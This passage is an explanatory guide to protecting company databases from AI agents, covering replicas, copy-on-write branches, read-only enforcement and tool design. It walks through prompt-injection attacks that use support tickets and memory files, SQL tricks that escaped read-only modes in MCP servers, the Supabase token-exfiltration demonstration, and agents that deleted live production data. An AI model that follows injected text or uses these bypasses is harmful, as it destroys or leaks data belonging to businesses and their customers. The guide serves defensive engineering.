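The agencies prefer "push-based or brokered architectures" for moving data from the plant to the AI system. In a push-based design, the plant sends data out, and the AI system has no standing connection through which to fetch it. In a brokered design, an intermediary between the two networks passes on only the readings or summaries the AI system needs. Where data must cross to the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which are holding areas where the operator can check the data. The aim is to prevent the AI system from becoming a permanent route into the plant for attackers.

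The retailer could use the push-based design by having its production network send order statuses to a second data store every few minutes. The agent could then tell the customer when her lamps had shipped, but even a malicious ticket could not alter an order through that link, and a badly written query could not slow down the checkout. The agent could still disclose anything in the second data store, and the guidance warns that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan.

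A refund needs a path back into production, and a brokered design can keep that path narrow. The agent would leave its refund request in a queue outside the production network. A small service inside the network would collect the request, check it and carry it out. Only the production side would open connections. An attacker who controlled the agent could file false refund requests, but couldn't search the production network for other databases or try stolen passwords on them.

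The guidance from CISA and its partners includes no measurements of how much these designs reduce the rate of incidents. The agencies are also cautious about AI that acts directly on machinery and want a person involved in those decisions, partly because trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

### Protecting the agent from the database

The database can also put the agent at risk. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and, in many products, on notes it keeps between sessions. If a company stores these in a database, anyone who can write to that database can change what the agent does.

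Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey, had this weakness. In February 2026 the security firm CodeWall pointed its own AI agent at Lilli, and within two hours the agent could read and write the production database. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the database held 95 system prompts, the instructions that governed how Lilli answered. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that an attacker could have changed these prompts without anyone noticing, which would have altered the chatbot's behaviour for 43,000 users. A company's usual review of new code wouldn't catch such a change, because the code stays the same.

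These reports describe what an intruder could have done to the prompts. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It also says an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Wharton's account says CodeWall's agent gained access to tens of millions of chat messages, some of them about client work. The two accounts conflict unless one uses "access" to mean the ability to read and the other uses it to mean actual reading. McKinsey's statement doesn't mention the prompts, so the accounts don't conflict on that point.

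The retailer can avoid this by keeping the support agent's instructions out of the order database, where an intruder could rewrite them. It could store them with its program code, where a colleague has to approve each change, and install them along with the program.

Memory is harder to protect because the agent needs to write some of it. Anthropic calls the poisoning of persistent memory a growing concern, since an injected instruction that reaches a memory file loads every time the agent starts. In Managed Agents, memory appears to the agent as a folder of text documents. The agent can read and write this folder by default, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. If the customer makes it read-only, the file system rejects any write, whatever the model outputs. Each change creates a new version, which the service keeps for at least 30 days, so staff can see what changed and restore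 the earlier text.

With these settings, the retailer could put its refund policy in a read-only folder and use a separate writable folder for each customer's tickets. A customer who planted a false policy in the agent's notes would then affect only how the agent handled her own later tickets. The version history would help staff remove the false note, but only after somebody had noticed it.

Logs need the same protection, because investigators rely on them after something goes wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five partner agencies co-wrote, recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs. In its hypothetical example, an agent that installs software updates can write almost anywhere on a company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent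 does both because its permissions allow it.

### Using a key without seeing it

Suppose the retailer runs the support agent in a virtual machine on a separate network, and only the proxy can fetch the refund credential. A ticket arrives with an injected sentence about a new full-refund policy, and the model requests an $80 refund for one broken lamp. The proxy confirms that the session is genuine and the destination is approved, attaches the credential and forwards the request, which the refund service accepts.

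The agent can misuse any access the credential grants without seeing the credential, because the proxy uses it on the agent's behalf. In Hardy's terms, the proxy is a second deputy, and it cannot check whose wishes the agent is carrying out.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical attack on a larger system, in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only when it first goes into service. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from an agent with permission to take it. Anthropic likewise observes that when hostile text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

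Hiding the key from the agent is still worthwhile. An attacker who steals a key can use it from anywhere until somebody changes it. Without the key, the attacker has to work through the agent, at the agent's speed, and the retailer can log every request and cut off the session. Hiding keys also helps against accidents such as the PocketOS deletion, which began with a stray token.

Some person or program must still be able to use a hidden key, which makes them a target. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an access key for a customer's workspace could start a session with any vault in that workspace. Someone with the retailer's workspace key could use the refund credential without reading it, so the retailer has to guard that key about as carefully as the passwords in the vault.

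The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using credentials that expire when a job is done and checking identity and permission again for every request. These measures give an attacker less time to exploit the agent's authority, but a false refund request takes only a moment, and it would pass an identity check because it does come from the agent. Anthropic's decision to hide tokens instead of relying on narrower ones makes sense against theft, but the harm from misuse depends on how much each token permits. One request can still delete the orders table if the credential behind the proxy belongs to a database administrator and the agent's tool passes on whatever command the model writes. The same request fails if the credential belongs to an account that can only create refunds.

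## What does it protect to give the agent a copy of the data?

An agent needs the live database to issue a refund, but it can use a copy for much of the other work a retailer might give it, such as counting last month's returns or writing code for the order system. An agent that can reach only the copy can't delete live orders by mistake (threat 1), and a hostile ticket can't make it change them (threat 3). Because it can't issue refunds at all, it also can't issue a wrong one (threat 6).

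The type of copy determines how well it protects against disclosure (threat 2), stolen credentials (threat 4) and overload (threat 5).

| Copy | How it is made | Age of the data | Can the agent write to it? | Threats it stops, besides 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read replica | A second server replays the live server's log of changes | A short delay, longer under heavy load | No | 1, 3, most of 5 |
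| Analytical store | A scheduled job loads data into a system built for reports | Minutes to a day | Only if its account allows it | 1, 3, 5 |
| Staging database | Staff restore a snapshot or load an export | Often weeks, until somebody refreshes it | Yes | 1, 3, 5 |
| Masked dataset | A program replaces personal details in another copy | At least as old as that copy | Usually | 1, 3, 5, most of 2 |
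| Branch | The storage system makes new pointers to the same data | Fixed when the branch is created | Yes | 1, 3, most of 5 |

None of the five reliably stops threat 4, because a copy can contain the original's passwords.

### Replicas, analytical stores and staging databases

PostgreSQL records every change in a log before it alters the data itself. The live server sends this log to a second server, the replica, which makes the same changes in the same order. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes connections to such a server as "strictly read-only", so an agent can't even create a temporary table there. If somebody deletes a table on the live server, the replica deletes it too, so a replica is not a backup.

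The read-only rule has two gaps. First, a query on the replica can still write to a remote database by using some database functions that reach other systems. Second, when the live server fails and the replica takes its place, existing connections stay open and PostgreSQL lets them start transactions that write. The agent could then change live orders, unless its account also lacks permission to write.

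A replica takes the work of answering the agent's queries off the live server, but a logged change may require the replica to remove old versions of rows that a slow query is still reading. Administrators can have the replica cancel the query, or postpone the change and leave everyone using the replica with older data. They can also have the live server keep the old versions for longer, which takes up space there but is no worse for that server than running the query on it directly.

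When a customer asks how much she has spent over the years, the agent can query an analytical store and read every order without slowing the checkout. According to *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), many of these systems keep data in files that never change, so an update writes new files and revises the list of files that make up a table. One of them, Apache Iceberg, lets staff load new data into an isolated branch and audit it before publishing it to everyone else. But companies often combine data from several systems in an analytical store, so an agent with access to it may be able to disclose more than one with access to the orders alone.

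A staging database is a full copy. Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, says that making each copy on Amazon's RDS for PostgreSQL requires restoring a snapshot or loading an export, and that each copy needs its own storage. Teams therefore tend to share one staging database. Prisma's *Ship risky schema changes with per-branch databases* argues that sharing stops working when several developers change the database's structure at the same time, because their migrations conflict. Agents working in parallel would have the same problem. Both companies sell the alternative, a separate database for each piece of work.

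A copy protects the original only if the agent cannot reach the original. The retailer in the earlier example of threat 1 had a staging database but still lost its live orders.

### Copy-on-write branches, step by step

A branch gives the agent a writable copy without the time and storage that a full copy takes. Databases store data in fixed-size blocks called pages. A branch shares each page with its parent until the page changes in either one, a method called copy-on-write. AWS's *Cloning a volume for an Amazon Aurora DB cluster* explains it with a database of four pages. The steps below apply that explanation to the retailer.

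1. The live database has a list that points to pages 1, 2, 3 and 4.
2. An engineer creates a branch. The storage system makes a second list that points to the same four pages, and copies no data.
3. A customer changes her address, which is on page 1. The storage system leaves page 1 alone and writes the new version to a new page, 1A. The live list now points to 1A, 2, 3 and 4, while the branch's list still points to the original page 1.
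4. The agent deletes every order on page 4 of its branch. The storage system writes a new page, 4B, and the branch's list now points to 1, 2, 3 and 4B. The live list still points to page 4, where the orders are intact.

If the database has 1,000 pages and the agent changes 100 of them, the branch needs storage for only those 100. Aurora can make up to 15 such copies of a database, and the 16th is a full copy. According to Neon's *Branching*, creating a branch puts no extra load on the parent, and each branch can have its own computing resources.

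The branch doesn't receive later changes to the live data. Databricks, which offers a similar service, tells customers to reset a branch when they need newer data from its parent. A reset also discards the agent's changes to the branch, so an agent halfway through a long job has a reason to keep working with old data.

*Introducing Consort* (2026) describes a system that gives coding agents a disposable branch for each piece of work. The agents run their tests on a database structured like the real one instead of a few invented rows. They can also try several solutions at once, each on its own branch, and keep the one that does best in the tests.

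### Why agents strain branching

A human developer might create one branch for a new feature and keep it until the feature is finished. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) studied how agents query databases in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* and found that they work differently. An agent usually starts without knowing how a company has organised its data, so it runs a rapid series of exploratory queries to find the best course of action. The paper calls this "agentic speculation".

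In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model made 44 attempts at tasks that required combining data from two databases. It averaged 12.7 queries per attempt, about seven of which only explored the tables and columns. Hints, such as which column held the relevant information, reduced the average to 10.4 queries. In another experiment, two small models translated questions into SQL, and extra attempts raised their success rates by 14 to 70 percent. Most of the extra work was repetition. Across 50 attempts at the same question, often less than a fifth of the query steps were distinct.

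These experiments only read data, but an agent that plans changes may need to try out the changes too. Liu and colleagues give the example of finding a new crew for a delayed flight, where each possible crew requires dozens of updates across several databases. The agent could make each set of updates on a separate branch, compare the results and discard all but one.

Liu and colleagues report that at Neon, agents created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks, which undo changes. The paper doesn't describe how the branches and rollbacks were counted, over what period, or whether the ratios are per user or in total, so the ratios are better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size.

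### What happened when researchers tested it

BranchBench, a benchmark that Ang, Durand and colleagues published in April 2026, measures how well databases handle workers that create a branch, change some data or structure, run queries to judge the result, and sometimes delete the branch. The researchers ran five workloads on Neon, Xata, TigerData, Dolt and two set-ups of ordinary PostgreSQL, with a limit of two hours for each workload. None of the six systems completed all five workloads, but Neon and Dolt were the most capable.

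| Workload | What the simulated agents do | Steps | Completed by Neon | Completed by Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Change the database for a new feature and run tests | 100 | 25 | All |
| Failure reproduction | Replay old transactions to find the one that caused an error | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | Try out different repairs to faulty records | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search | Explore sequences of decisions, such as which warehouse ships each order | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
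| Simulation | Play out many possible futures for the stock | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

TigerData completed only failure reproduction. Xata completed nothing, partly because the company cut off the researchers' access during the tests. Both PostgreSQL set-ups completed failure reproduction and simulation, in which the worker discards each branch right after using it.

Neon and Dolt failed for opposite reasons. Neon gives every live branch its own computing instance. Queries run fast, but starting an instance takes time, and the hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at once. The benchmark counted a step as failed when this limit prevented Neon from creating another branch, so much of Neon's poor score reflects the limit. Dolt runs all its branches in one process and stores the database as a tree. Creating a branch is almost instant because it only adds a pointer to the top of the tree,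 but queries have to go down through the tree, which takes longer as branches and changes accumulate.

Ang and colleagues found that Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching to one. Dolt was 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon at reading data. The researchers ran Dolt on their own server but could only use Neon over a network, which accounts for part of Neon's delay in branching. The gap in reading depended heavily on the query. Dolt was faster than Neon at fetching a single row, and did worst on queries that read a range of rows.

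The same Columbia University research group returned to these results in July 2026 in *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that creating branches was 25 to 1,500 times slower, but in the original paper the 1,500 figure is for switching branches. It also repeats that Neon needed 43 times more storage in one workload, but omits the earlier paper's warning that Neon's storage statistics were not fully reliable.

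*Agentic Data Environments* points out that an agent's work also involves files, running programs and data in memory, which need to stay consistent with the database. A faster database would not solve this problem. If an agent moves to a new branch of the database but keeps the same Python program running, the program's stored description of the tables may be wrong. If the agent copies the program but not the database, its experiments in one copy affect the other. The researchers are building a tool that copies all of this together. In preliminary tests, it saved a gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing container tool.

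How much this matters to the retailer depends on what it wants to use branches for. Reproducing failures needed ten branches, created one after another, and five of the six set-ups could handle this. Current products can easily support a few coding agents with a branch each. The workloads with hundreds of simultaneous branches represent what the researchers expect agents to need, but nobody has shown that ordinary business tasks require that many.

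### The copy holds the same secrets

By default, a new Neon branch contains all of its parent's data. A branch of the retailer's live database therefore includes every customer's name and address, and an agent that follows an injected instruction can disclose them from the branch as easily as from the original. *Agentic Data Environments* describes branching as providing "state safety" but not "data safety".

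For data safety, the paper proposes rules about how an agent may combine data and where it may send the results. The database adds each rule to the agent's query and enforces it as the query runs. One rule might allow an agent that prepares tax returns to count at most half of a restaurant bill as a business expense. Enforcing rules this way added almost no delay to a standard set of analytical queries in any of five database systems. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether queries broke a simple rule, and the models scored 0.4 on a scale where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms. But the database can enforce these rules only inside its own queries. Once the agent has copied an address into a prompt or a file, something else has to track it, and the paper leaves that to future research.

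A copy can also share login credentials with the original. An Aurora clone inherits the original's main username and password. According to Neon's *Protected branches*, accounts on a new branch normally keep the passwords they had on the parent. Neon generates new ones only if the customer has marked the parent as protected, which requires a paid plan. Without that setting, an agent that finds an administrator's password on its branch can use it on the live database if it can reach that database over the network.

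A copy's permissions can also go out of date. In Databricks' service, withdrawing an account's permissions on one branch doesn't affect the others. If the retailer discovers that an agent can see too much and restricts its account on the live database, the agent can still read the same data on a branch made last week.

Masking replaces names, addresses and card numbers with invented values before the agent gets the copy. The replacements have to be consistent, so that all of one customer's orders still belong to the same invented person. The masking program also has to find personal details in free text, such as a phone number in the middle of a complaint. Even then, someone who knows the customer might recognise them from an unusual purchase. Neon's schema-only branches avoid these difficulties by copying the structure of the database without any rows, but then the agent can't test its code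 on realistic data.

Masked data is good enough for most development work, but it is no use to the support agent, which has to tell a customer what happened to her real order.

### A refund based on data 30 seconds old

Suppose the support agent looks up orders on a replica that runs 30 seconds behind production but sends refund requests to the live refund service. The customer with the broken lamp has filed a ticket and also phoned the shop.

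1. At 10:00:00 a colleague on the phone refunds her $40. The live database now shows $40 of her $80 still refundable.
2. At 10:00:10 the agent looks up the order. The replica shows it as it was at 9:59:40, with no refund and the full $80 refundable.
3. At 10:00:25 the agent requests a $40 refund. The live database checks that refunds on the order won't exceed $80, finds that they will come to exactly $80, and accepts.
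4. At 10:00:30 the colleague's refund appears on the replica.

The customer has received all her money back for one broken lamp, although each refund was legal and looked correct to whoever issued it. The agent could not have known about any refund issued in the 45 seconds before its own, because the replica was 30 seconds behind and the agent took another 15 seconds to decide. That gap would have been 15 seconds if the agent had read from the live database, or a day if it had worked from a branch made the previous morning.

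The agent can also make this mistake with its own refund. If it issues the refund and checks the replica five seconds later, it won't see that refund and may issue another. The $80 limit would block a third refund but not the second.

The delay varies because a long query on the replica can hold up incoming changes, so the retailer can't make the replica safe for refunds by telling the agent to wait 30 seconds. The refund service should recheck the live order inside the transaction that makes the refund, and refuse if somebody has already refunded that lamp. The agent can then use the replica to find orders and explain them to customers.

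Copies can also differ from production in how they behave. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes agents investigating faults using a test system that ran an older version than production. Some of the faults were deadlocks, in which each transaction is waiting for something another has locked. These appeared only when many transactions were running on the production servers at once, so an agent with an exact copy of the data could still have missed them.

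### The way back into production

Work done on a copy is usually useful only if the results can be applied to the original. The retailer can't replace the live database with the agent's branch, because the branch lacks the orders customers have placed since the agent started. Ang, Durand and colleagues found that only Dolt had full built-in support for both comparing two branches and merging them. With most other products, engineers have to turn the agent's work into a script and run it on the live database.

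Merging can also combine changes that were allowed separately but break a rule together. Suppose the agent records an $80 refund on its branch while a colleague records a $40 refund on the live database. Each refund is within the $80 limit where it was made, but together they total $120. Because the refunds are separate rows, a merge that checks only for rows changed on both sides would not detect a conflict. A person or program has to check the combined result before it takes effect.

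Replit, whose agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live data in 2025, now gives every app a development database for the agent to experiment in and a production database for the app's customers. According to the company's documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, but when the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies the structural changes made in development to production. If the agent has deleted a column from the development database, publishing also deletes that column and its data from the production database.

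Before changing the production database, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of production for testing the new version, and requires the user's approval. The temporary copy is optional, and the approval step relies on the user understanding what the agent did. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm during publishing that it was a rename, Replit drops the data.

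Publishing transfers row-level security policies as well as the structure of the tables. These policies are database rules that decide which rows each user may see. If an agent loosens one to get a test working, it could let customers see one another's records once the user publishes. Publishing does not transfer triggers, the small programs that a database runs automatically when data changes. If the agent's app relies on a trigger to write the audit history, the history will work in development but be missing in production.

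The agent also writes the app's code, and the published app has its own connection to the production database. A faulty refund function written by the agent can therefore damage live records even if the agent never connects to that database. Having two databases doesn't protect against mistakes that remain in the code when the user publishes the app.

Some users would rather have one database. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying" for an app under active development. Others suggest connecting the published app to the development database, or asking the agent to write a script that copies development data into production.

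Some databases on Replit seemed separate but were shared. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

### Should agents use production data at all?

Replit lets its agent read production data through a replica. Supabase, which hosted the database that lost 22 tables in July 2026, goes further and advises customers not to connect agents to production data. That loss and Lemkin's both support this advice, because the same mistakes on a copy would have wasted only a few minutes.

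Liu and colleagues expect that agents may become the main users of databases, and want to rebuild databases to suit them. An agent would attach a note to its query explaining what it wanted to know and how exact the answer had to be. The database could give rough answers while the agent was exploring and do shared work only once. It could also offer hints, for example that a column contains full state names when the agent had searched for "CA". For updates, the database would provide thousands of nearly identical branches and undo the failed ones very quickly. This is a research proposal, and they have tested only some of the assumptions behind it.

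*Agentic Data Environments* supports redesign for a different reason. It argues that people judge automation by its worst failures, so a more reliable model will not persuade a company to trust an agent with its accounts if a catastrophe is still possible. It calls for the database and everything around it to limit the damage. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* gives a practical argument for access. Its agents got stuck more often because they couldn't see what they needed than because they reasoned badly. The paper still rejects general access and recommends a purpose-built layer for querying production safely.

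Advocates of redesign don't want agents to experiment on live orders; they propose branches for that. The disagreement is over whether agents should see real customers' data and the current state of the business. The retailer loses little by following Supabase's advice and giving a coding agent a masked branch, except when a fault appears only in production. The support agent couldn't do its job under the same advice, because a copy can't reliably show whether a colleague has just refunded the lamp, and the refund itself has to happen in the live database.

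## Does read-only access make an agent safe?

The support agent needs to read current orders from the live database, but it doesn't need to change them to look them up. The retailer could therefore give the agent read-only access and send refunds through a separate service. While the restriction holds, the agent can't delete orders by mistake (threat 1) or follow instructions in a hostile ticket to alter them (threat 3). It can still disclose what it reads (threat 2) or slow down the checkout with a badly written query (threat 5).

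How well the restriction holds depends on which component refuses the writes. Engineers can put the refusal in five places.

| Place | How it refuses a write | What must fail for a write to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A sentence tells the model not to change anything | The model requests a write anyway |
| Tool | Code inspects each query and rejects those that look like writes | The query takes a form the programmer didn't foresee |
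| Transaction | The tool opens a read-only transaction before running the query | The query text ends the transaction |
| Account | The database checks what the account may do | Somebody has given the account too much authority, or a function lends it more |
| Replica | The server accepts no changes from anyone connected to it | The replica takes over as the live server, or a query reaches another system |

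If the prompt, the tool or the transaction fails to block a command, the database still checks the account's permissions. An account that can only read orders would limit the damage in all three cases.

### From a sentence to a replica

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested how well prompt instructions keep models from calling forbidden tools. On 200 tasks designed to provoke violations, three models called forbidden tools at rates of 4 to 37 percent. The rate fell to zero when a proxy removed those tools from the models' tool list and also checked each call, which added less than 2 milliseconds per request. Ordinary support tickets would probably cause fewer violations. But removing a tool doesn't help if the agent has a single tool that runs any SQL, because reads and writes both go through it.

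That kind of tool needs a filter that examines the query itself. The simplest filters check that the query starts with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. CIRCL's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw*, an entry in a Luxembourg database of security flaws, explains that this check fails because a SELECT can call a function that changes data.

More complex filters have failed too. In August and September 2026, AWS published at least four bulletins about gaps in the read-only modes of its MCP servers.

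- AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) concerns a filter that overlooked two query steps that write their results to the database.
- In AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), comments placed inside a query could hide a forbidden statement from the filter.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. A separate analysis with the same title, *CVE-2026-85787*, reports that the filter blocked the command for changing a session's settings but missed a function that does the same thing.
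- The flaw in AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) let a query start programs on the database's own server, though only if the agent's account had the authority to do so.

A filter can miss dangerous reads as well. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) reports that another product, Postgres MCP Pro, didn't check function names in one part of the query, so an attacker could read files on the server. Filters are fragile because their programmers have to anticipate every way to change a database through SQL, and database makers keep adding features. AWS calls its own read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the database account's permissions are the effective boundary.

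The database can also refuse writes for the length of a transaction. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction rejects changes to any table except temporary ones, along with every command that creates, alters or removes a table. An administrator can make this the default for an account, but the account can switch it off for its own session. *All your GUCs in a row*, a series of articles on PostgreSQL's settings, calls the default "a guardrail, not a sandbox", and postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only* says it is "not really a security setting". The default works well for a reporting program that has no reason to write, but an agent that has just read a hostile ticket may try to write.

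Restricting the account is more robust, because the agent can't grant itself permissions it lacks. AWS recommends a dedicated account that can connect to the database and read only the tables the agent needs. The account should never be a superuser, PostgreSQL's term for an administrator who bypasses most permission checks. A superuser can read stored credentials and disconnect other users.

A replica gives stronger protection, because even an administrator's account can't change its tables. PostgreSQL needs a transaction number for every change, and a replica can't issue one. The replica also rejects any request to leave read-only mode. The agent's account still needs restricting, because the replica will accept changes if it takes over from the live server.

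### The flaw in the reference Postgres server

In November 2024 Anthropic released a small MCP server for PostgreSQL as a reference implementation for other developers to learn from. It let an agent run read-only queries and see how the tables were organised. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows that the server's protection depended entirely on the transaction mode.

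1. It took the text of the query from the agent's request.
2. It picked an open database connection from a pool that all requests shared.
3. It started a read-only transaction.
4. It sent the text to the database and collected the result.
5. It rolled the transaction back and returned the connection to the pool.

The flaw was in step 4, because the server used a software library that accepts several SQL statements at once, including one that ends the current transaction. The read-only rule applied only within that transaction, so if a query ended the transaction and then deleted the tables, the database carried out both statements. The rollback in step 5 then had nothing to undo. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user says that a query is part of preparing a migration and asks the agent to run it exactly as written. The agent passes it on, and the database deletes every table.

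Datadog classes this as SQL injection, but a parameterised query can't fix it because the tool was built to let the agent write the whole command. The fix sends the agent's text as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement, so the text can no longer end the transaction and then run another command.

Datadog recommends a restricted account whether or not the server has been repaired. With a restricted account, the deletion would have failed even on the flawed server. The account also protects against future mistakes of this kind. The same mistake has already recurred in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, as Sawicki describes in *CVE-2026-48774*. ProxySQL's read-only tool ran a harmless query followed by a command to rename a table. It returned only the query's result, so an agent or a person reading the reply would not have known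 that the table had changed. This attack also required an account that could write to the database.

A restricted account was not enough for the reference server, though, because of the pool in step 2. Opening a connection takes time, so programs keep several open and reuse them. Any setting changed on a connection stays in effect for the next user. Datadog ended the read-only transaction and then set the time limit for queries to one millisecond. An account can do this without permission to write data. Any later query on that connection, including those from other users, failed if it took longer than a millisecond. The server discarded a connection only after it had been idle for 10 seconds, so the setting could last a long time on a busy system. The repair therefore also closes the connection after every request, which makes each request a little slower because it has to open a new one.

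A security researcher reported the flaw eight days after the first release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch on April 1, 2025. Zed Industries, which had its own version of the server, released a fix on April 9. Anthropic corrected the source code on May 29 and archived the project the same day. But when Datadog published its findings in August, npm, the registry JavaScript developers use to install packages, still had the flawed version.

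Developers kept installing Anthropic's Postgres MCP server after its official withdrawal. In August 2025, a month after the withdrawal, Datadog counted 21,000 downloads a week from npm and another 1,000 from Docker Hub. Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* later listed 63,270 a week from npm. Pauly reports in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* that monthly downloads rose from 100,059 in November 2025 to 312,391 five months later. Pauly sells a competing product, but Socket's figures are of a similar size. Download counts don't show how many production databases are exposed, because they include demonstrations and automated test runs that reinstall the package each time. Pauly attributes the growth to the install command still working, while the warning is in a GitHub archive that people following an old tutorial may never visit.

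### The lethal trifecta

If the retailer gets all of this right, no query from the agent can change the database, and some prompt injections will fail completely. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious description while summarising products and deletes the table. With a properly restricted account, the database would reject the deletion.

Stealing data doesn't require write access. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, fetching the private data and sending it to the attacker. This attack fails if any one of the three is missing.

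An agent can leak data in ways that can be hard to spot, such as requesting a web page, loading an image from an address that contains the data, or giving the user a link to click. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions until one version gets through.

The retailer's support agent has all three. It can read the orders, customers write the tickets it reads, and it sends replies. Replies go out by email or chat, so making the database read-only doesn't block them.

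### A support ticket that exposed other tables

In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated the lethal trifecta on Supabase, the database host in the July 2026 deletion. Willison quotes the main steps in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer runs a support system on Supabase and uses Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent connects to the database through Supabase's MCP server using the service role, an account exempt from the database's row-level security policies.

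An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions addressed to the agent. Later, a developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets, and the agent follows the instructions. It reads a private table of access tokens for other services, then adds the contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

The service role had permission to run every query in this attack. The attacker had no access to the tokens, but the agent did, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The demonstration needed only one MCP server, whereas Willison notes that in most such attacks a user has combined several servers that each supply part of the trifecta.

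Read-only access would have stopped this attack, because the agent had to write to the database to get the tokens out. Willison makes this point but still sees "enormous risk" in a read-only connection. If the agent could also open web pages, for example, it could send the tokens out that way.

Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), says that nobody had reported a customer's data leaking through MCP. This offers only some reassurance, because a company can easily miss a leak in which every query is authorised. Supabase also says that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Its claim is consistent with the demonstration, since the rules worked as designed and the agent's account was exempt from them.

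Supabase regards prompt injection as the main concern even in read-only mode. It wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow any instructions inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool. It also experimented with models that look for dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and concluded that guardrails alone aren't enough.

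This is why Supabase tells customers to keep agents off production data and connect them to development databases, branches or anonymised data instead. But many people who build apps with AI have no separate development database, according to the article. For those who must connect to real data, Supabase's documentation recommends read-only mode, limiting the server to one project and turning off groups of tools the agent doesn't need. It also advises against offering the server to customers, because the server acts with the developer's permissions. For the same reason, the retailer's support agent shouldn't use it.

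Supabase's read-only mode runs queries through a restricted database account, which is stronger than the transaction mode that failed in Anthropic's server. It also disables the other tools that make changes, such as those for deploying code or merging a branch into production, which the account's limits would not restrict. Supabase recommends this mode but does not turn it on by default, so a developer who connects to the server's basic address without adding the option gets an agent that can write.

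The company also advises users to approve each tool call by hand, but warns that they will tire of this and that part of a request may be off the screen. Other companies have been moving away from constant approval. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* notes that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which asks the user for fewer approvals, the default in Claude Code on three of its paid plans.

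### Other costs of reading

An agent that reads a password may be able to use it to write, as some agents did when Kaya and colleagues tested them. A read-only account therefore shouldn't be able to read tables that contain credentials.

Even without an attacker, the rows an agent reads normally go to the company that runs the model. Pauly points out that the reference server let the agent read every column, so an agent reading a users table that included secret keys would send those keys to that company too.

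Pauly also found that the server had no limit on how long a query could run or how many rows it could return. One query could occupy a connection for an hour, and another could try to put an entire table into the model's prompt. The retailer needs both limits because they protect different things. When a customer asks what she has spent over the years, the database may have to read every order to return a single number. A row limit would allow that query, but a time limit would stop it. The tool should enforce the time limit itself by cancelling slow queries, since Datadog's test showed that a query can sometimes change the database's own limit.

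According to *All your GUCs in a row*, a slow query on a replica can by default hold up incoming changes for up to 30 seconds before the server cancels it. Queries share those 30 seconds, so if one uses most of them, the next may get very little. A harness that automatically retries a cancelled query can keep causing the same conflict.

The least obvious problem is that a SELECT can call any function the account has permission to run, and the function may do more than return a value. PostgreSQL requires programmers to label functions with side effects as "volatile", but the label is for query planning and doesn't stop a read-only account from calling them. If the retailer's database has a function that emails an order confirmation, a query that calls it for every row could send thousands of emails. A read-only transaction wouldn't prevent this, because it blocks only changes to the database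 itself.

A PostgreSQL function can run with its owner's permissions, so an account that isn't allowed to change a table may still be able to change it by calling a function. A developer might write one that lets warehouse staff cancel orders without being able to edit the whole table. By default, every account can call a new function, including the support agent's, so the agent could also cancel an order with a SELECT. A read-only transaction would block the cancellation, unless the query text could end the transaction first. The retailer should use both protections and also withdraw the default permission, so that the agent's account can call only the functions that staff have approved for it.

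## How can an interface limit what the agent is able to ask for?

An account that can read the retailer's orders table can read every order in it. Even with a well-restricted read-only account, then, a hostile ticket could get the support agent to disclose a stranger's order (threat 2). The retailer can close this gap by how it designs the agent's tools. The model acts only by naming a tool and supplying values for its parameters, so a request that no tool can express never reaches the database.

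### Three versions of an order look-up

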